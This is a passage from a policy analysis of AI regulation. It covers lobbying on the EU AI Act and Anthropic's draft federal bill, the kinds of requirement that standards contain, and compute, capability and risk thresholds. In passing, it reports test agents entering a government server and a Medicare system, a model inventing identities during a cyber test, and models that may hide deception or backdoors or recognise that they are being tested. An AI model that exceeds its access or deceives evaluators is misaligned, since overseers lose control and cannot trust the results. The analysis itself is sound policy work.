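The published drafts show some of what changed, but not who requested each change. The first draft, for example, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks, while the final Code leaves it out of the four risks that every signatory to its safety chapter must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Developers may have asked for the shorter list, or the chairs may have decided that discrimination fits better under the AI Act's other rules. Meta refused to sign the Code, which makes it unlikely that the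 companies dictated the result.

### OpenAI's request in 2022

OpenAI's lobbying on the AI Act is better documented. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023), a TIME article by Billy Perrigo, describes it using documents he obtained from the Commission under freedom of information rules.

OpenAI met European Commission officials in June 2022 and sent them a seven-page paper that September. In the paper, OpenAI argued that its GPT-3 language model was not a high-risk system in itself, although customers could use it for high-risk purposes. The company also opposed an amendment that would have classed an AI system as high-risk if it generated text or images that people could mistake for human work. It thought the AI Act's separate duties to label such content were sufficient.

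The final Act largely matches these requests. It classes systems as high-risk according to their use, and a general-purpose model does not become high-risk merely because somebody could use it in a high-risk way. The Act omits the amendment on human-like text and images but keeps a duty to label AI-generated content.

OpenAI was at most partly responsible for this. Google and Microsoft had also argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to a high-risk purpose. The Commission's original 2021 proposal already classified systems by use, so OpenAI was partly defending an existing approach. Legislators then added a separate set of duties for general-purpose models, which OpenAI had not requested in its paper. An OpenAI spokesperson told TIME in 2023 that the company supported a separate category for such models.

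The documents show that OpenAI privately asked for lighter treatment and that the law moved in that direction, but they do not show that the law would have been different without OpenAI. The company's argument had merit, since a model poses different risks when it drafts letters than when it screens job applicants. However, the outcome leaves much of the compliance work to OpenAI's customers, who know less than OpenAI does about how the model was trained.

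### Anthropic's draft bill of 2026

In 2026, Anthropic wrote a complete federal AI safety bill and shared it with members of Congress. The bill turns a framework that Anthropic had published in June into legal text. The draft is private, but the law firm Baker Botts summarises it in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

In that framework, the rules apply only to developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. These limits spare small companies the cost of compliance, which counts against the suspicion that Anthropic wants to burden new competitors. But a company that earned $400 million a year from AI and spent $900 million on research would be exempt, however dangerous its model was.

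Covered developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers, and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer and its models. If they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, they would have to report it within 72 hours. California's SB 53 requires no outside review, so on this point Anthropic is proposing a heavier duty for itself than that law imposes.

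The power to block a model is much narrower. The government could use it only against a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. This list omits chemical weapons, which SB 53 includes in its definition of catastrophic risk. Even then, the Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

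This limit would directly benefit Anthropic, whose models the government targeted with export controls in June 2026. Under the draft, officials would first have to convince a judge. That requirement protects developers against arbitrary or political orders, but a judge may take days to decide about a model that is already causing harm.

The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Companies would gain a single set of rules, but California might lose the power to impose stricter ones, such as the 48-hour reporting deadline and licensed auditors that its governor proposed in November. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a position paper from an American advocacy group, accepts a narrow override only if the federal law first meets minimum conditions, including mandatory standards that the government ultimately sets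 and independent checks for which the government is initially responsible. Anthropic's draft provides for outside evaluators, but ARI argues that a private market for such checks does not yet exist.

No one can yet tell whether Anthropic's request will shape a final law. The company's draft is one of several competing proposals in Congress, and it borrows language from California's laws, so legislators have also influenced the company. If Congress passes a frontier AI law, comparing its coverage limits, list of blockable risks and override of state laws with Anthropic's draft would help show the company's influence.

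### When a developer's own documents define the law

Developers gain a different kind of influence when a law requires, for example, adequate accuracy but nobody has defined "adequate". Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that the developers' own documentation then defines in practice what the law requires. To show that it complies, a provider must choose a measure and a limit and explain in writing why they are sufficient. If the system later harms someone, a court or regulator will look for a benchmark, and the provider's documents may be the only detailed one available. The first decisions are then likely to refer to those documents, which later providers can copy.

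The article gives the example of an agency that uses AI to detect fraud. If no standard sets an acceptable rate of false accusations, the agency or its supplier will choose one. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud over childcare benefits, using a risk-scoring algorithm that disproportionately targeted parents with immigrant backgrounds. A published error limit might have forced an earlier correction, but none existed, and an authority that ignored its victims' complaints might have ignored a standard as well.

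US employment law shows that a government can specify how to measure compliance when a statute does not. The Civil Rights Act prohibits hiring practices that produce unjustified disparities but does not specify how to measure them. Federal guidelines issued in 1978, the source of the 80% rule of thumb, supplied a method for paper-and-pencil tests. Agencies have not written an equivalent for AI hiring tools, so the companies that run these tools decide how to apply the old method.

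Just Security proposes testing a rule by whether a regulator can use it to judge a provider against something other than the provider's own choices. California's SB 53 mostly fails this test because each developer writes the framework it has to follow.

Among Europe's new standards, EN 18286 gives regulators an external benchmark for a provider's quality management, but the draft risk management standard lets the provider decide what risk is acceptable. The gap that Just Security describes can therefore remain even once a standard exists.

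The argument is strongest for the first few years of a law. A provider's documents do not bind a court, and a provider that sets itself a lenient limit risks losing in court after building its product around that limit. Regulators can also compare documents from several companies and ask why one accepts twice as many errors as another. Someone denied a loan cannot make that comparison and probably will not know that the lender's supplier chose the standard.

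### Telling expertise from capture

Developers and their defenders reply that nobody else has the necessary knowledge. The Commission made a similar argument to the Ombudsman, saying that turning legal duties into technical specifications requires industry expertise and that companies are the main users of those specifications. The argument is even stronger for frontier models, because someone who has never trained one may require a test that is impossible or easy to cheat.

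Companies sometimes ask for heavier duties. Anthropic's draft would require the company to undergo outside reviews. In September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. Both companies also supported California's SB 813, a bill on independent verification of AI systems.

These examples make it hard to argue that developers always lobby for weaker rules, but they do not prove that the proposals serve the public best. A company may accept a duty it already meets in order to avoid a stricter one, or may find a national law worth the compliance costs if it replaces several state laws. ARI also says that the three leading developers have each walked back or worked around their own safety commitments over the past two years. A company's support for a rule today is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave if compliance becomes expensive.

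Individual changes to a standard's text would provide better evidence. Suppose a developer asks a committee to delete a maximum error rate because no single rate suits every use. If the request reflects honest expertise, the developer should be able to publish test results that show the problem, and researchers without ties to the industry should find them convincing. The developer should also be willing to consider a separate rate for each use. If it rejects every alternative and only companies that would bear the cost support it, capture becomes the more likely explanation.

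To apply this method, researchers would need successive drafts, the name and employer of whoever proposed each change, and the reasons given. They could then check whether companies' proposals were adopted more often than those of other participants with equally good evidence. They could also compare what a company requested in private with what it said in public, as was possible with the documents on OpenAI. Most of this material is unavailable under JTC 21's confidentiality rules.

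### Safeguards that standards bodies have tried

The EU funds four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers in standards work. Their grants total about €4.2 million a year on average, of which the trade unions' body, ETUC, receives €366,000. The money has to cover standards for every industry, not only AI.

The funding has enabled real participation. The small-business organisation chairs the JTC 21 working group responsible for risk management and quality management, and the consumer organisation has experts in all the working groups. ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness and coordinates the public *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which had about 500 subscribers when CEN and CENELEC described their transparency measures to the Ombudsman. But none of the four organisations can vote on a standard.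 The national bodies decide, and they can reject what the organisations have persuaded a working group to accept.

Official supervision is another safeguard. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) said it was much more involved in the AI standards than usual, and it later reported that seven of its officials were registered as observers. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found several problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. The Commission had used the consultancy Ernst & Young to assess drafts of earlier standards, but it decided to assess the AI standards itself. This avoids a conflict of interest, because Ernst & Young works for technology companies and has staff on JTC 21.

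Public bodies commonly publish votes. The Council of the EU, for example, publishes how each member state votes on legislation. CEN and CENELEC's list of transparency measures for JTC 21 includes a website, a LinkedIn group and the newsletter, but no record of votes. Publishing the national bodies' votes would let people in each country ask their own body why it supported a text.

The Internet Engineering Task Force conducts most of its technical discussions on public mailing lists, where anyone can see who proposed what. JTC 21 would find this hard to copy because CEN and CENELEC sell their standards and want to protect the drafts. But naming the experts' employers and the consultants' clients would not reveal any of the text they sell, and would cost very little.

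## What kinds of requirement can a standard contain?

A published standard can still leave most of the important decisions to the developer. It can state a principle, require a process, require disclosure, describe a test method, set a result the product must reach, or prescribe a design. Each type generally leaves the developer less room than the one before to decide what compliance means.

The order is a simplification because a requirement can be strict in one respect and loose in another. A rule that a filter must block 95% of dangerous requests sets the result but lets the developer choose the method, whereas a rule that the filter must search for certain keywords specifies the method without saying how many dangerous requests it must block. Most standards also mix several kinds of requirement, sometimes in the same clause.

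### Principles

A principle sets a goal and lets the developer decide how to reach it. China's standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654, translated into English as the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), includes a principle among many more specific clauses. It requires providers whose services support critical infrastructure, medical information, psychological counselling or similar uses to have protective measures "appropriate to the level of risk and the scenario".

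An inspector would have to ask what could go wrong, what the provider has done about it and whether a careful provider would have done more. Two competent inspectors could reach different conclusions. A provider could also describe its existing measures as appropriate and so comply without becoming any safer. The inspector would need an independent assessment of the risk to prove the provider wrong.

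European product law deliberately uses principles. CEN's enquiry draft of EN 18286, the quality management standard, defines an essential requirement as the results to attain or the hazards to deal with, "without specifying the technical solutions for doing so". It lists seven groups of these requirements in the AI Act, including data governance, record-keeping and human oversight. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply this detail, but those written so far mostly specify processes.

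### Process requirements

A process requirement requires a developer to carry out an activity without specifying the result. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, requires an organisation to assess its AI risks at planned intervals. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 requires a provider to "determine and systematically review" the legal requirements that apply to its AI systems. It also requires the provider to write a compliance strategy that covers data management, monitoring after sale and serious incidents.

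The draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, sets out a longer sequence of steps. A provider establishes criteria for acceptable risk, identifies hazards and estimates the probability and severity of each harm. It compares these estimates with its criteria, adds controls, tests the system and then evaluates the remaining risk, for each hazard and overall. The analysis covers foreseeable misuse, including intentional misuse. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, the draft is expressly not meant for managing risks to the organisation itself.

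An inspector of such a process looks mainly at records. For EN 18286, these would include the compliance strategy and evidence that somebody reviewed the list of legal requirements. For prEN 18228, they would be in the "risk management file", which contains everything the process produces. The inspector can fairly easily confirm that the work was done, but needs to know the product to judge whether it was done well.

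Suppose the maker of a recruitment tool decides that the tool may wrongly reject one in five qualified applicants, tests it against this criterion and files the passing result. Because prEN 18228 requires objective criteria, the company would have to justify its choice. But the standard sets no acceptable level, so an inspector who thinks one in five is far too many cannot cite a limit that the company has exceeded.

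The draft of EN 18286 also lets providers choose how to demonstrate compliance with the essential requirements. They can use cited harmonised standards, the Commission's common specifications, other standards or their own technical solutions. The draft gives the example of a maker of AI fall detectors that relies on a method it developed after an in-depth risk assessment. This freedom is sensible because no committee could write a detailed standard for every such product, but it means that an inspector may face an unfamiliar method at each company.

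Process requirements are still useful. A company is unlikely to control a hazard that it never looked for, and its records can help investigators after an accident. Process requirements also become outdated more slowly than test methods.

### Disclosure requirements

A standard can require a developer to disclose information. Under GB/T 45654, the provider of a chatbot must tell users about the service's limitations, the models and algorithms it uses, and the personal information it collects. This information should appear somewhere easy to see, such as the homepage or the service agreement. Providers that offer a model through a programming interface must include the information in the documentation.

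An inspector can check whether a provider has published the required information by opening its website. But the provider can meet the requirement to describe limitations by saying that answers may contain errors, which is true of every model and gives users almost no help in deciding when to trust this one.

The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice requires much more, because signatories must justify their decisions in the model report they send to the AI Office. Officials can check whether the report is complete and, if they get access to the model, whether the report is accurate.

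If the Code required only disclosure, a developer could report a serious risk and release the model anyway. It therefore also requires signatories to decide whether the risk is acceptable, although they write the criteria themselves.

Disclosure makes a product safer only if readers can act on it. For example, a customer can choose another supplier, or a regulator can ask further questions. Both are easier if companies report the same facts in the same format.

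### Test methods

A test method describes how to measure something without necessarily saying which result is good enough. For example, EU law sets the nickel limit for earrings, and the standard describes how to test for it. GB/T 45654 contains both limits and test methods, with the test methods in an appendix marked "for reference".

To test a model's answers, the provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers 31 types of risk. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions at random and judge the model's answers by hand. They also test answers to at least 1,000 questions with software, such as keyword searches or a text classifier. They use separate question banks to check whether the model refuses questions it should refuse and answers those it should answer.

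| What the assessors test | Minimum sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Model's answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Model's answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
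| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

An inspector can repeat these tests and compare the results, which is a large advantage over reading a company's account of its own diligence. The question bank is the weak point, because the rules don't specify how hard the questions must be. They do fix the bank's size and the number of questions on each risk, and they require the provider to update it at least monthly. But a provider that assesses itself could fill the bank with easy questions and get a better score from the same model.

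### Performance requirements

A performance requirement sets a measured result that a product must reach and lets the provider choose how to reach it. For example, GB/T 45654 requires at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to be free of all 31 risks. The provider may achieve this by cleaning its training data, training the model further or using another method.

An average can hide a complete failure on one subject. Each of the 17 risks in the first two groups, including the promotion of terrorism or extremism, needs at least 50 questions. If a model answers all 50 terrorism questions in a 2,000-question bank unacceptably and the rest acceptably, 97.5% of its answers are acceptable.

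The refusal test might not catch this model either. A bank of 500 questions that the model should refuse needs to include only 20 on terrorism. A model that answers those 20 and refuses the other 480 has a refusal rate of 96%, one point above the minimum. A separate clause requires the model to refuse questions that obviously seek illegal content, so an inspector could still object, but the model would meet the numerical threshold. A minimum pass rate for each risk would close this gap.

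The larger limitation is what the questions cover. The Standardization Administration of China divides the 31 risks into five groups:

- eight types of content that violate "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion of state power and harming the national image, but also violence, pornography and terrorism;
- nine types of discrimination;
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property;
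- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and breaches of privacy;
- two types of inaccurate or unhelpful content in services with higher safety needs, such as medical information.

None of the 31 mentions biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Instructions for a weapon might count as content that endangers national security or that other laws prohibit. But a provider could meet every rule on coverage without including any questions about weapons, so a regulator would learn very little about catastrophic risk even from a score of 99%.

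A provider cannot pass the test by making its model refuse every sensitive subject, because the questions that the model should answer include some about China's political system, history and ethnic groups.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, doubts that the authorities can enforce its stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly. Several of those companies, including Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, helped draft the standard.

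### Design requirements

A design requirement specifies how a developer must build or equip a system. For example, GB/T 45654 requires providers to keep the computing environment where they train a model separate from the one where they run it for users. The separation may be physical or logical (enforced by software) and is meant to prevent data leaks and improper access.

An inspector can check whether two environments are separate by studying the network settings and trying to reach one from the other. A company could meet a requirement to separate them but gain little security if it gave the same large group of employees passwords to both.

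The same standard's reference methods call for the provider to keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords and update it at least once a week. Anyone can count the keywords and check the date of the last update. A user can often get around such a list by misspelling a word.

Design requirements work best when engineers already know that a measure is effective. If the technology changes, a company may have to keep paying for a measure that now has little effect, while a better one would not count towards compliance.

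### When principles or rules suit frontier AI

A committee has to choose between kinds of clause. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) analyses this choice for frontier AI. It describes a spectrum from principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", to specific rules, such as a duty to evaluate every system for dangerous capabilities using a set protocol.

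Rules specify what developers must do and are cheaper to enforce than principles, but whoever writes them must already know what good practice is. Rules also go out of date and encourage companies to comply superficially or look for loopholes. Schuett and colleagues give Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal as an example. Principles cover cases that nobody foresaw and leave room for better safety measures, but they give companies less certainty and can make it unclear who is responsible when a company interprets them badly.

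Some scholars treat "performance-based" regulation as another name for regulation by principle, because both leave open how to meet the requirement. This equivalence fits a broad goal such as protecting a car's passengers, but it fits the Chinese 90% pass rate poorly because the provider has no say in the result it must reach.

Schuett and colleagues recommend setting the level of detail separately for each frontier AI requirement, and deciding whether that detail belongs in a law, a regulation or a voluntary standard. For now, they recommend that governments mainly mandate principles, with specific rules where practice is mature enough to support them. They also want regulators and independent parties to closely oversee how developers interpret the principles, and governments to urgently build their own expertise. The requirements would probably become more specific over time.

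This advice depends on seven assumptions:

- the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly;
- many safety practices are still immature;
- developers are best placed to improve those practices;
- developers' incentives differ from the public interest;
- regulators have limited expertise and information;
- regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules;
- developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

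The paper accepts that more detailed rules may be better if some of these assumptions are wrong. The most doubtful one is that regulators can judge a company's practices, because this takes information as well as skill. The Australian government could not have judged how OpenAI supervised its test agents in the summer of 2026, since it did not know that one of them had entered a government server. A regulator with so little information would probably do better with a few simple rules that it can check.

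The proposal therefore depends on close oversight, and a government that adopts only the principles has followed the easier half of the advice. California's SB 53 comes close to doing this. The EU follows the advice more fully, since its Commission can itself investigate a model.

The assumption about uncertainty is more plausible for the companies the paper covers. OpenAI and Google can pay lawyers to interpret a vague duty, but a small firm that sells a recruitment tool may struggle to do so. It might prefer a strict numerical limit to a principle it could misinterpret.

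Regulation can become less detailed as an industry matures. Schuett and colleagues note that American nuclear regulation moved towards principles from the 1990s because the detailed rules had been burdensome and had failed to prevent major accidents such as Three Mile Island. They add that nuclear regulators, unlike AI regulators, initially had more expertise than the industry, because the US military had developed the technology first.

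### What safety frameworks and risk standards each lack

Frontier developers' safety frameworks and established risk-management standards have almost opposite weaknesses. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with standards such as ISO 31000 on risk management, its AI counterpart ISO/IEC 23894, and ISO 14971 on medical devices. It largely sets aside ISO/IEC 42001 because that standard covers the management of an organisation more broadly.

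The frameworks tend not to define risk or explain why a company chose its thresholds. A threshold usually describes a dangerous capability, often through a catastrophic scenario, without estimating how probable or severe the harm would be, so a reader cannot tell whether a company's top level for cyberattacks represents the same danger as its top level for biological weapons. The frameworks also seldom explain how the company combines results from several tests or state whether it has set aside enough staff and money to do the work.

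Another gap is in finding risks that nobody has listed yet. Risk-management standards require a procedure for finding hazards, but most of the frameworks start with a fixed list of catastrophic ones. Meta's framework is a partial exception because it mentions workshops with outside experts to identify new risks.

Risk-management standards lack much of what is specific to frontier AI. ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 do not explicitly cover reporting serious incidents, and risk-management standards rarely mention testing by outsiders. They generally do not include preliminary tests that trigger a deeper evaluation, which Anthropic and Microsoft use to decide where to focus their effort. AI standards such as ISO/IEC 23894 rarely mention safeguards like filters against misuse or staged model releases.

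Some of the standards' advice is hard to apply to a general-purpose model. Before assessing the risks, a company is supposed to define the context in which people will use its product. The maker of an insulin pump can do this, but a developer can do it only partly for a model that both writes software and drafts letters.

Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the two. Meta's framework, for example, connects its risk thresholds to three decisions: stop development, do not release, or release. A standard could require every developer to do the same and to justify each threshold by the probability and severity of the harm.

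The comparison relies on public documents, so it cannot show what the companies do internally, as its authors acknowledge. Several authors work for organisations that write or promote standards, including the Standards Council of Canada, which may make them more hopeful about what standards can add, but they still criticise the standards substantially. The harder problem is that a combined document could still let each company decide how much risk is too much, as prEN 18228 does.

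### One rule about biological weapons, written six ways

Suppose a law says that a model must not materially help a novice make a biological weapon. A standards committee could leave this as a principle or turn it into any of the other five kinds of clause. The numbers below are only for illustration.

| Kind | Possible clause |
|---|---|
| Principle | The model must not materially help a novice make a biological weapon. |
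| Process | Before each release, the developer assesses whether the model could give a novice such help and records its reasoning. A named executive approves the conclusion. |
| Disclosure | The developer gives the regulator its test results, a list of the safeguards in use during the tests and its reasons for releasing the model. It publishes a summary. |
| Test method | 200 adults without laboratory training attempt a harmless substitute task. A random half may use the model and the internet, and the others only the internet. Graders do not know who used the model. |
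| Performance | In this test, the success rate with the model is at most five percentage points higher than without it. |
| Design | The developer removes listed types of scientific papers from the training data and runs a filter that blocks requests on listed topics. |

The principle covers every way a model could help, including ways nobody has thought of. But the developer has to decide who is a novice and what counts as material help. If it decides that repeating textbook biology is not material help and the regulator disagrees, the regulator may discover this only after the release.

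The process clause requires someone to examine the problem, makes a named person responsible for the answer, and creates records that an inspector can read. However, it does not require the model to be safe, and a developer that carries out a poor assessment and approves it has still complied.

Disclosure lets people outside the company find weaknesses in that assessment and compare it with other developers' assessments, but it doesn't let them stop the release. Full results might also show a would-be attacker where the model is most useful, so the detailed version has to go only to officials, which means fewer people can check it.

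The test method gives "novice" and "help" definite meanings, so two laboratories can compare their results, but these meanings are narrower than the original ones. A harmless task may require different skills from making a real weapon, and an attacker may have months when the participants have days. The developer may also improve the model during the trial, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

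A performance limit specifies when a developer must not release a model. If 4 of 100 novices succeed without the model and 12 of 100 succeed with it, the difference is eight percentage points and the model fails. If 8 succeed with it, the difference is four points and the model passes, even though it doubled the number of successful novices. A committee could limit the ratio instead, but then a rise from one person to three would look alarming even though it might easily be chance.

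The choice of baseline matters as much as the number. If the people without the model may use the internet, they may also use rival chatbots, and as those improve, the new model adds less. Every developer could pass the test each year while novices became more capable of making a weapon. Ziosi and colleagues note that OpenAI's framework explicitly measures "marginal risk" against a baseline, and some others seem to do so too. A standard could avoid this problem by fixing the baseline at what novices can do without any AI.

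The design clause is the easiest to inspect, and the developer knows exactly what to build. But it no longer mentions novices or weapons. A determined user may rephrase a request to get past the filter, and a thief who copies the model can run it without the filter. The filter may also block a vaccine researcher's legitimate requests. An attacker could even use the published list of topics to learn what to look for.

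A committee would therefore do best to combine several of these clauses. The principle could remain in the law to cover unforeseen cases, while a technical body maintains the test method and updates it more often than the law. The design clause could set a minimum but let a developer replace the filter after showing that another safeguard works better. A performance limit should wait until researchers know how well success at the substitute task predicts success with a real weapon.

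### Which safety measures a standard can specify now

The biological-weapon rule is difficult because nobody can safely test the thing that matters. Several other safety measures are much easier to specify.

A standard can require developers to secure their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The standard can require encryption, access limited to a few people, approval by two employees before anyone copies the weights, and alerts when large files leave the network. An inspector can check each of these measures and hire specialists to try to break in. Passing these tests would not prove that the weights are safe from a well-funded foreign intelligence service, but computer security specialists have decades of experience with such controls.

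Logging also suits tight rules. A standard can list the events that a system must record, the details of each record and how long the company must keep them. CEN's draft of EN 18286 mentions a precedent, the existing standard EN 62586-2, which specifies how much detail to log for each type of event.

The draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, requires anyone who applies it to follow another document on logging, transparency and human oversight. That document is also still a draft, so delaying it could also delay the risk management standard.

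Logs help only if someone reads them. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only when it reviewed its old test runs, so a logging clause could also set a deadline for companies to review what their agents did.

A standard can set the deadlines, recipients and contents of incident reports, as the Code of Practice already does. An inspector can check whether a company met a deadline by comparing the date of discovery with the date of the report. Defining an incident is harder, and a company with a narrow definition can meet every deadline while reporting almost nothing.

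Today, a standard can specify only a process for other measures, such as searching for new risks, choosing thresholds, consulting the people a system affects, and deciding whether safeguards are sufficient. It can require certain people to do this work and specify what they must record, but no general rule gives the right answer for every model.

Tests for dangerous capabilities fall between the two groups. AISI can have several models attempt the same simulated cyberattack and compare the results, so a usable test method exists for cyberattacks, but governments and developers haven't agreed which score should prevent a release. For now, a standard could require the test and leave the release decision to the developer or regulator. It could also require a full report of the test conditions, such as the tools the model had, the length of each attempt and the safeguards that were on.

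No accepted test can show that a model has no deceptive aims. Evaluators can sometimes catch a model deceiving people, as AISI did when Claude Mythos 5 invented identities during a cyber test. But if a model behaves honestly in every test, it may be honest, the tests may have missed the situations in which it deceives, or it may have recognised that it was being tested.

GB/T 45654 has a similar difficulty with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. Providers must regularly inspect their models for backdoors and deal with any they find. An assessor verifies this by reviewing the provider's technical plans and inspection records. The standard includes no test that would show a model is free of backdoors.

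At present, a clause on deceptive aims in AI models could only require a developer to search for signs of deception, describe how it searched and report what it found. A certificate under that clause would confirm only that the search took place, but a customer might easily think it means the model is honest.

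## Can a standard set a numerical limit on capability or risk?

A standard can set a numerical limit on the computing power used to train a model, on what the model can do, or on the harm it may cause. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. The public cares about harm, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably for a frontier model. Capability is easier to assess than harm and a better guide to danger than computing power, and most developers' safety frameworks rely on it.

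At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds above which they would consider a severe risk intolerable unless they had adequately reduced it. They could define the thresholds by capability, estimated risk or other factors. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue that the different kinds of threshold cannot replace each other. They would use compute thresholds to identify models that deserve scrutiny, and capability thresholds to trigger safety measures. Ideally, they would use risk estimates to decide whether those measures are enough, but they consider today's estimates too unreliable.

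### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of tokens in the training text, then by six, because each parameter takes part in about two operations to process a token and four to learn from it. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would need about 6 × 10^25 operations, which is six times the EU's threshold and 60% of California's.

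An inspector can check the amount of computation a developer reports for training against its hardware. If 20,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations per second and run at 40% of that rate for 90 days, they perform about 6.2 × 10^25 operations. Purchase records and electricity bills would expose a developer that reported a tenth of that total. The law still has to define what counts toward the total, for example whether it includes later rounds of training or the computing power used to produce artificial training data.

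Because a developer can forecast its compute, the threshold also works before training starts, when there is no model to evaluate.

Compute is only an indirect measure of risk. Koessler and colleagues call it a "very imperfect proxy", since it predicts capability only roughly and capability predicts risk only roughly. Compute also becomes a worse predictor of capability over time as developers find better training methods. If new methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about two years. A fixed threshold would then miss models as capable as those it was meant to cover.

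A model's capability also depends on how much computing power it uses after training. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning benchmarks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at several levels of reasoning effort. In its standard test, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The training compute was the same in both cases.

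A compute threshold should therefore not decide whether a developer may release a model, and existing laws mostly don't use it that way. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to notify the government and report their test results if they trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. The EU also places extra duties on developers whose models exceed its threshold, but it does not ban those models.

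### Capability

A capability threshold specifies an ability that requires extra safety measures if a model has it. For example, a developer might decide not to release a model that can carry out a complete attack on a company network unless certain safeguards are in place.

To apply a capability threshold, the developer evaluates the model and compares the results with a level it chose in advance. If the model exceeds that level, the developer adds safeguards or delays the release. Evaluations measure something closer to the real danger than the number of operations used in training, and an outside tester with access to the model can repeat them.

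Besides capability, risk depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get access to it and how well their targets can defend themselves. Safety frameworks mostly leave out how likely the harm is, and Koessler and colleagues point out that this can make a threshold too strict.

Some harms don't show up as capabilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a review of what researchers and standards bodies have yet to resolve, gives risks to fundamental rights as an example. A model that ranks job applicants unfairly may be no more capable than one that ranks them fairly. A standard would have to measure the unfairness directly, and people would first have to agree on how to define it.

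### Risk

A risk threshold sets the maximum acceptable probability of a given harm. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion (10^-9) per flight hour. If 10,000 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year, a type of failure exactly at this limit would happen about once every 33 years.

Nuclear regulators in the United Kingdom use two limits for the risk of death to a member of the public. A risk above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". In many industries that use two limits, a company whose risk falls between them must keep reducing it until the cost of further measures is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Regulators can also require an accident that kills 1,000 people to be much less likely than one that kills ten.

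For AI, Koessler and colleagues propose using a risk threshold mainly to set the capability threshold. Someone first decides how much risk is acceptable. Researchers then build a risk model, which traces the steps from a capability to a harm, and use it to find the capability level at which risk would exceed that limit without safeguards. The developer tests for that capability before release.

Suppose a regulator decides that a model may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a successful biological attack. The regulator assumes that five groups attempt an attack each year and that all of them can use the model. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most 0.02 percentage points. If there are actually 50 groups, the limit should be 0.002 points. A trial in which 100 novices use the model and 100 do not cannot detect either change, because one extra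 success among 100 novices changes the success rate by one percentage point.

The regulator would have to fill that gap with expert judgement about how success in a harmless task relates to success in a real attack. This is a serious limitation, but the calculation is still useful because it makes the assumptions explicit. Someone with better intelligence about these groups can dispute the figure of five, but would have nothing specific to correct in a bare statement that the model is "acceptably safe".

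Risk thresholds have other advantages. They can express the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, so a company can spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm. They let the company choose its safeguards. And a company that sets its limit in advance cannot easily decide after the tests that whatever it found is acceptable.

However, a company that must stay below a limit has a strong incentive to produce a low estimate. Someone also has to decide how to weigh a model's benefits against its harms, how much the safeguards may cost, and how cautious to be when the estimates are uncertain. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limit. For now, they want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them.

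Methods for estimating the risks have improved since that proposal. Ziosi and colleagues describe one that divides an attack into steps, estimates how much AI helps with each, and combines the results into an overall estimate. Researchers have applied it to nine cyberattack scenarios. But there is little historical data on rare catastrophes, and a single score can hide how uncertain the estimates behind it are. The EU's Code of Practice accepts estimates such as "moderate" or "critical" in place of a number.

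### What a run of clean tests can prove

A performance limit such as "the model may fail in at most 1% of cases" looks easier to apply than a limit on the risk of an attack, because a developer can run the model many times and count the failures. But a small number of tests cannot show that a model meets a very low limit, even if it passes all of them.

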